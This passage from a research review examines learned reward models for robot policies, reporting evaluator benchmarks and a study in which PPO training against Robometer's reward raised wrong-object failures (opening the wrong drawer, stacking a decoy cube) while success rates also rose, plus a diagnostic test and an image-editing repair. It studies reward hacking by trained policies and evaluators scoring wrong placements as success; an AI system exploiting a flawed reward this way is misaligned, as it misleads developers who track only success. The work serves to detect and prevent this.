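OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest F1 for falls of any evaluator using one camera, at 0.37. RoboReward missed nearly all the falls because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes, but it is still useful for sorting a collection of videos. Mattson and colleagues found in 2024 that accuracy on whole attempts poorly predicts how well a reward guides an agent, and these results extend that finding to much larger models and real robots. Larger versions of the same model scored about the same as smaller ones.

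Half of the falls should be read cautiously because they occur when the program withdraws temporary credit it gave to an attempt that then failed. An evaluator that never gave the credit would be right about the object but would miss the fall. In the clearer cases, when a drop or failed release caused the fall, the general models shown a whole video detected only 12% to 39% of cases. When the robot put an object in the wrong place, they detected at most 6%, and no specialised model detected more than half. In one video, the robot releases a product into the wrong basket, and the score from Claude Opus 5.5 rises to full completion. Unlike a drop, a neat placement in the wrong spot looks like success unless the model checks the destination against the instruction.

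The scores of 17 of the 27 evaluators also agreed better with elapsed time than with the reference on most of the 131 attempts in which progress was lost or never completed. The standard metric, correlation with time, does not reveal this, because a program that ignored the video and reported only the elapsed time would score a perfect 1. Potential-based shaping would limit the harm from such scores, but it requires a separate reward that correctly defines the task.

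The camera tests partly support the objection that reward models get too little visual information. Hiding the decisive part of the scene lowered the step-by-step accuracy of 24 of the 26 evaluators tested. On views that showed nothing of the task, six of the seven general models reported progress in 55% to 99% of steps when they compared two images at a time, but the prompt forced a guess by allowing only "closer" or "further" as answers. When the same models scored a whole video, their scores stayed almost constant, which is sensible when nothing is visible. GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for falls on 205 clips rose from 0.35 to 0.51 with three synchronised cameras.

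### Training a policy against a learned reward

A policy trained on a reward can learn any behaviour that scores well, including mistakes that were rare before training. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a reward model passes the two checks that developers usually make: the model scores successes above failures, and the policy succeeds more often as it trains.

In Luo and colleagues' main task, a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet while the drawer above it is already partly open. The robot commits a *wrong-object failure* if it pulls the upper drawer more than 2 cm further and does not complete the task. Luo and colleagues first trained a policy on demonstrations, then trained it further with PPO for 5,040 practice attempts. The reward was Robometer's estimate of success in some runs, RoboReward's grade in others, and the true distance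 the middle drawer opened in a control group. They tested every policy on the same 512 starting conditions and read the outcomes from the simulator.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| True drawer opening | 31.1% | 15.7% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| RoboReward | 23.1% | 25.7% |

Under both learned rewards, the policy succeeded more often but also opened the wrong drawer much more often. All five Robometer runs showed this pattern. Training on Robometer led to 9.2 more wrong-object failures per hundred attempts than training on the true reward, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 13. The success rate rose by ten points, so a developer who tracked only that rate would have missed the increase in wrong-object failures.

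Robometer had also passed the accuracy check. If one picks a success and a failure at random from the starting policy's attempts, the success scores higher 85% of the time. But 83% of the failures were attempts that achieved little, and successes beat those 91% of the time. Against wrong-object failures, successes scored higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Averaging the two gives

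0.83 × 0.91 + 0.17 × 0.54 = 0.85

so the easy cases hide the hard one. Robometer responded to the act of opening a drawer more than to which drawer the instruction named. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

### Why successes and failures rise together

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula close to the maximum-entropy model. If training rewards high scores but penalises straying from the starting policy, the best policy changes the frequency of each attempt as follows:

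new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(β × score)

β measures how strongly training favours high scores. When β is small, a kind of attempt becomes more common if its average score is above the average of the attempts it competes with. In the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. If every attempt had the average score of its kind, β = 2 would give 30% successes and 23% wrong-object failures, close to the 27% and 25% that training produced. Wrong-object failures can therefore become more common without outscoring successes, as long as they outscore the many attempts that achieve nothing.

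The formula is only approximate for full training, because a policy can also learn new behaviour. Luo and colleagues tested it more closely in a restricted version of training, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences. Across 26 settings, predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89.

They also predicted the results of training in advance, on a task where the robot stacks a red cube with a similar decoy nearby. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed with stacking the right cube and would become more common only if it scored higher. It did in one of three arrangements, where its average score was 0.67 against 0.55. As predicted, training on Robometer raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. Training on the true reward eliminated them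 even in the arrangement where Robometer had increased them.

This gives developers a test to run before training. They record the starting policy's attempts once, label the outcomes, and check whether wrong-object failures outscore the attempts they compete with. The test needed 120 to 512 attempts and was right in all nine studies, with seven of the predictions made in advance. Someone must think of the relevant failure first, because the test can't separate a failure from the others if nobody labels it.

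These results seem to conflict with Liang and colleagues' robot experiments, where practice on Robometer's reward taught the policy to avoid moving the wrong object. The formula could explain the difference, since the outcome depends on how each failure scores in a particular scene, and a half-open drawer next to the target is a hard case. However, the training method that Liang and colleagues recommend also increased wrong-object failures in the drawer task. That method adds a cost per step and ends an attempt once Robometer judges it successful. In related drawer tests, Robometer's success detector accepted 89% of wrong-object failures and only 73% of successes.

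### A repair that edits the scene

Lowering the optimisation pressure only slowed the problem. Scoring each attempt under an instruction that named the wrong drawer, then subtracting that score, did not help either. Luo and colleagues suggest training reward models on harder negative examples that show the right action on another object in the same scene. The swapped instructions in current training sets seldom provide such examples.

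Their own remedy edits the images given to the reward model, Robometer, and leaves the model unchanged. After each simulated attempt, a program returns every object not named in the instruction to its original position and renders the images again. If the robot wrongly opened only the upper drawer, the edited images show that drawer in its original position, so the attempt gets a low reward. The average score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. After training, success reached 31.3% and wrong-object failures stayed at 16.0%, about the same as with the true reward. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

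Re-rendering the images without moving anything did not help, so the repair works by resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed in the drawer task because successful attempts also nudge the other drawers.

Luo and colleagues then ran the simulation-trained policies on a real Franka arm with a matching cabinet, without further training. Each row of the table covers 120 trials.

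| Reward used in simulation | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| True drawer opening | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Robometer with edited images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Both the wrong-object failures and the repair carried over to the real robot. The gap of 14.2 points between Robometer and the true reward has a wide 95% interval, from about 4 to 25 points, but all three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any policy trained on the other two rewards. Robometer's scores on videos of the starting policy's real trials also predicted the problem, averaging 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials.

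The repair needs a simulator that can restore each object's position, so it would be hard to use when a physical robot is practicing. It also does not affect mistakes with the named object, such as dropping it or putting it in the wrong place.
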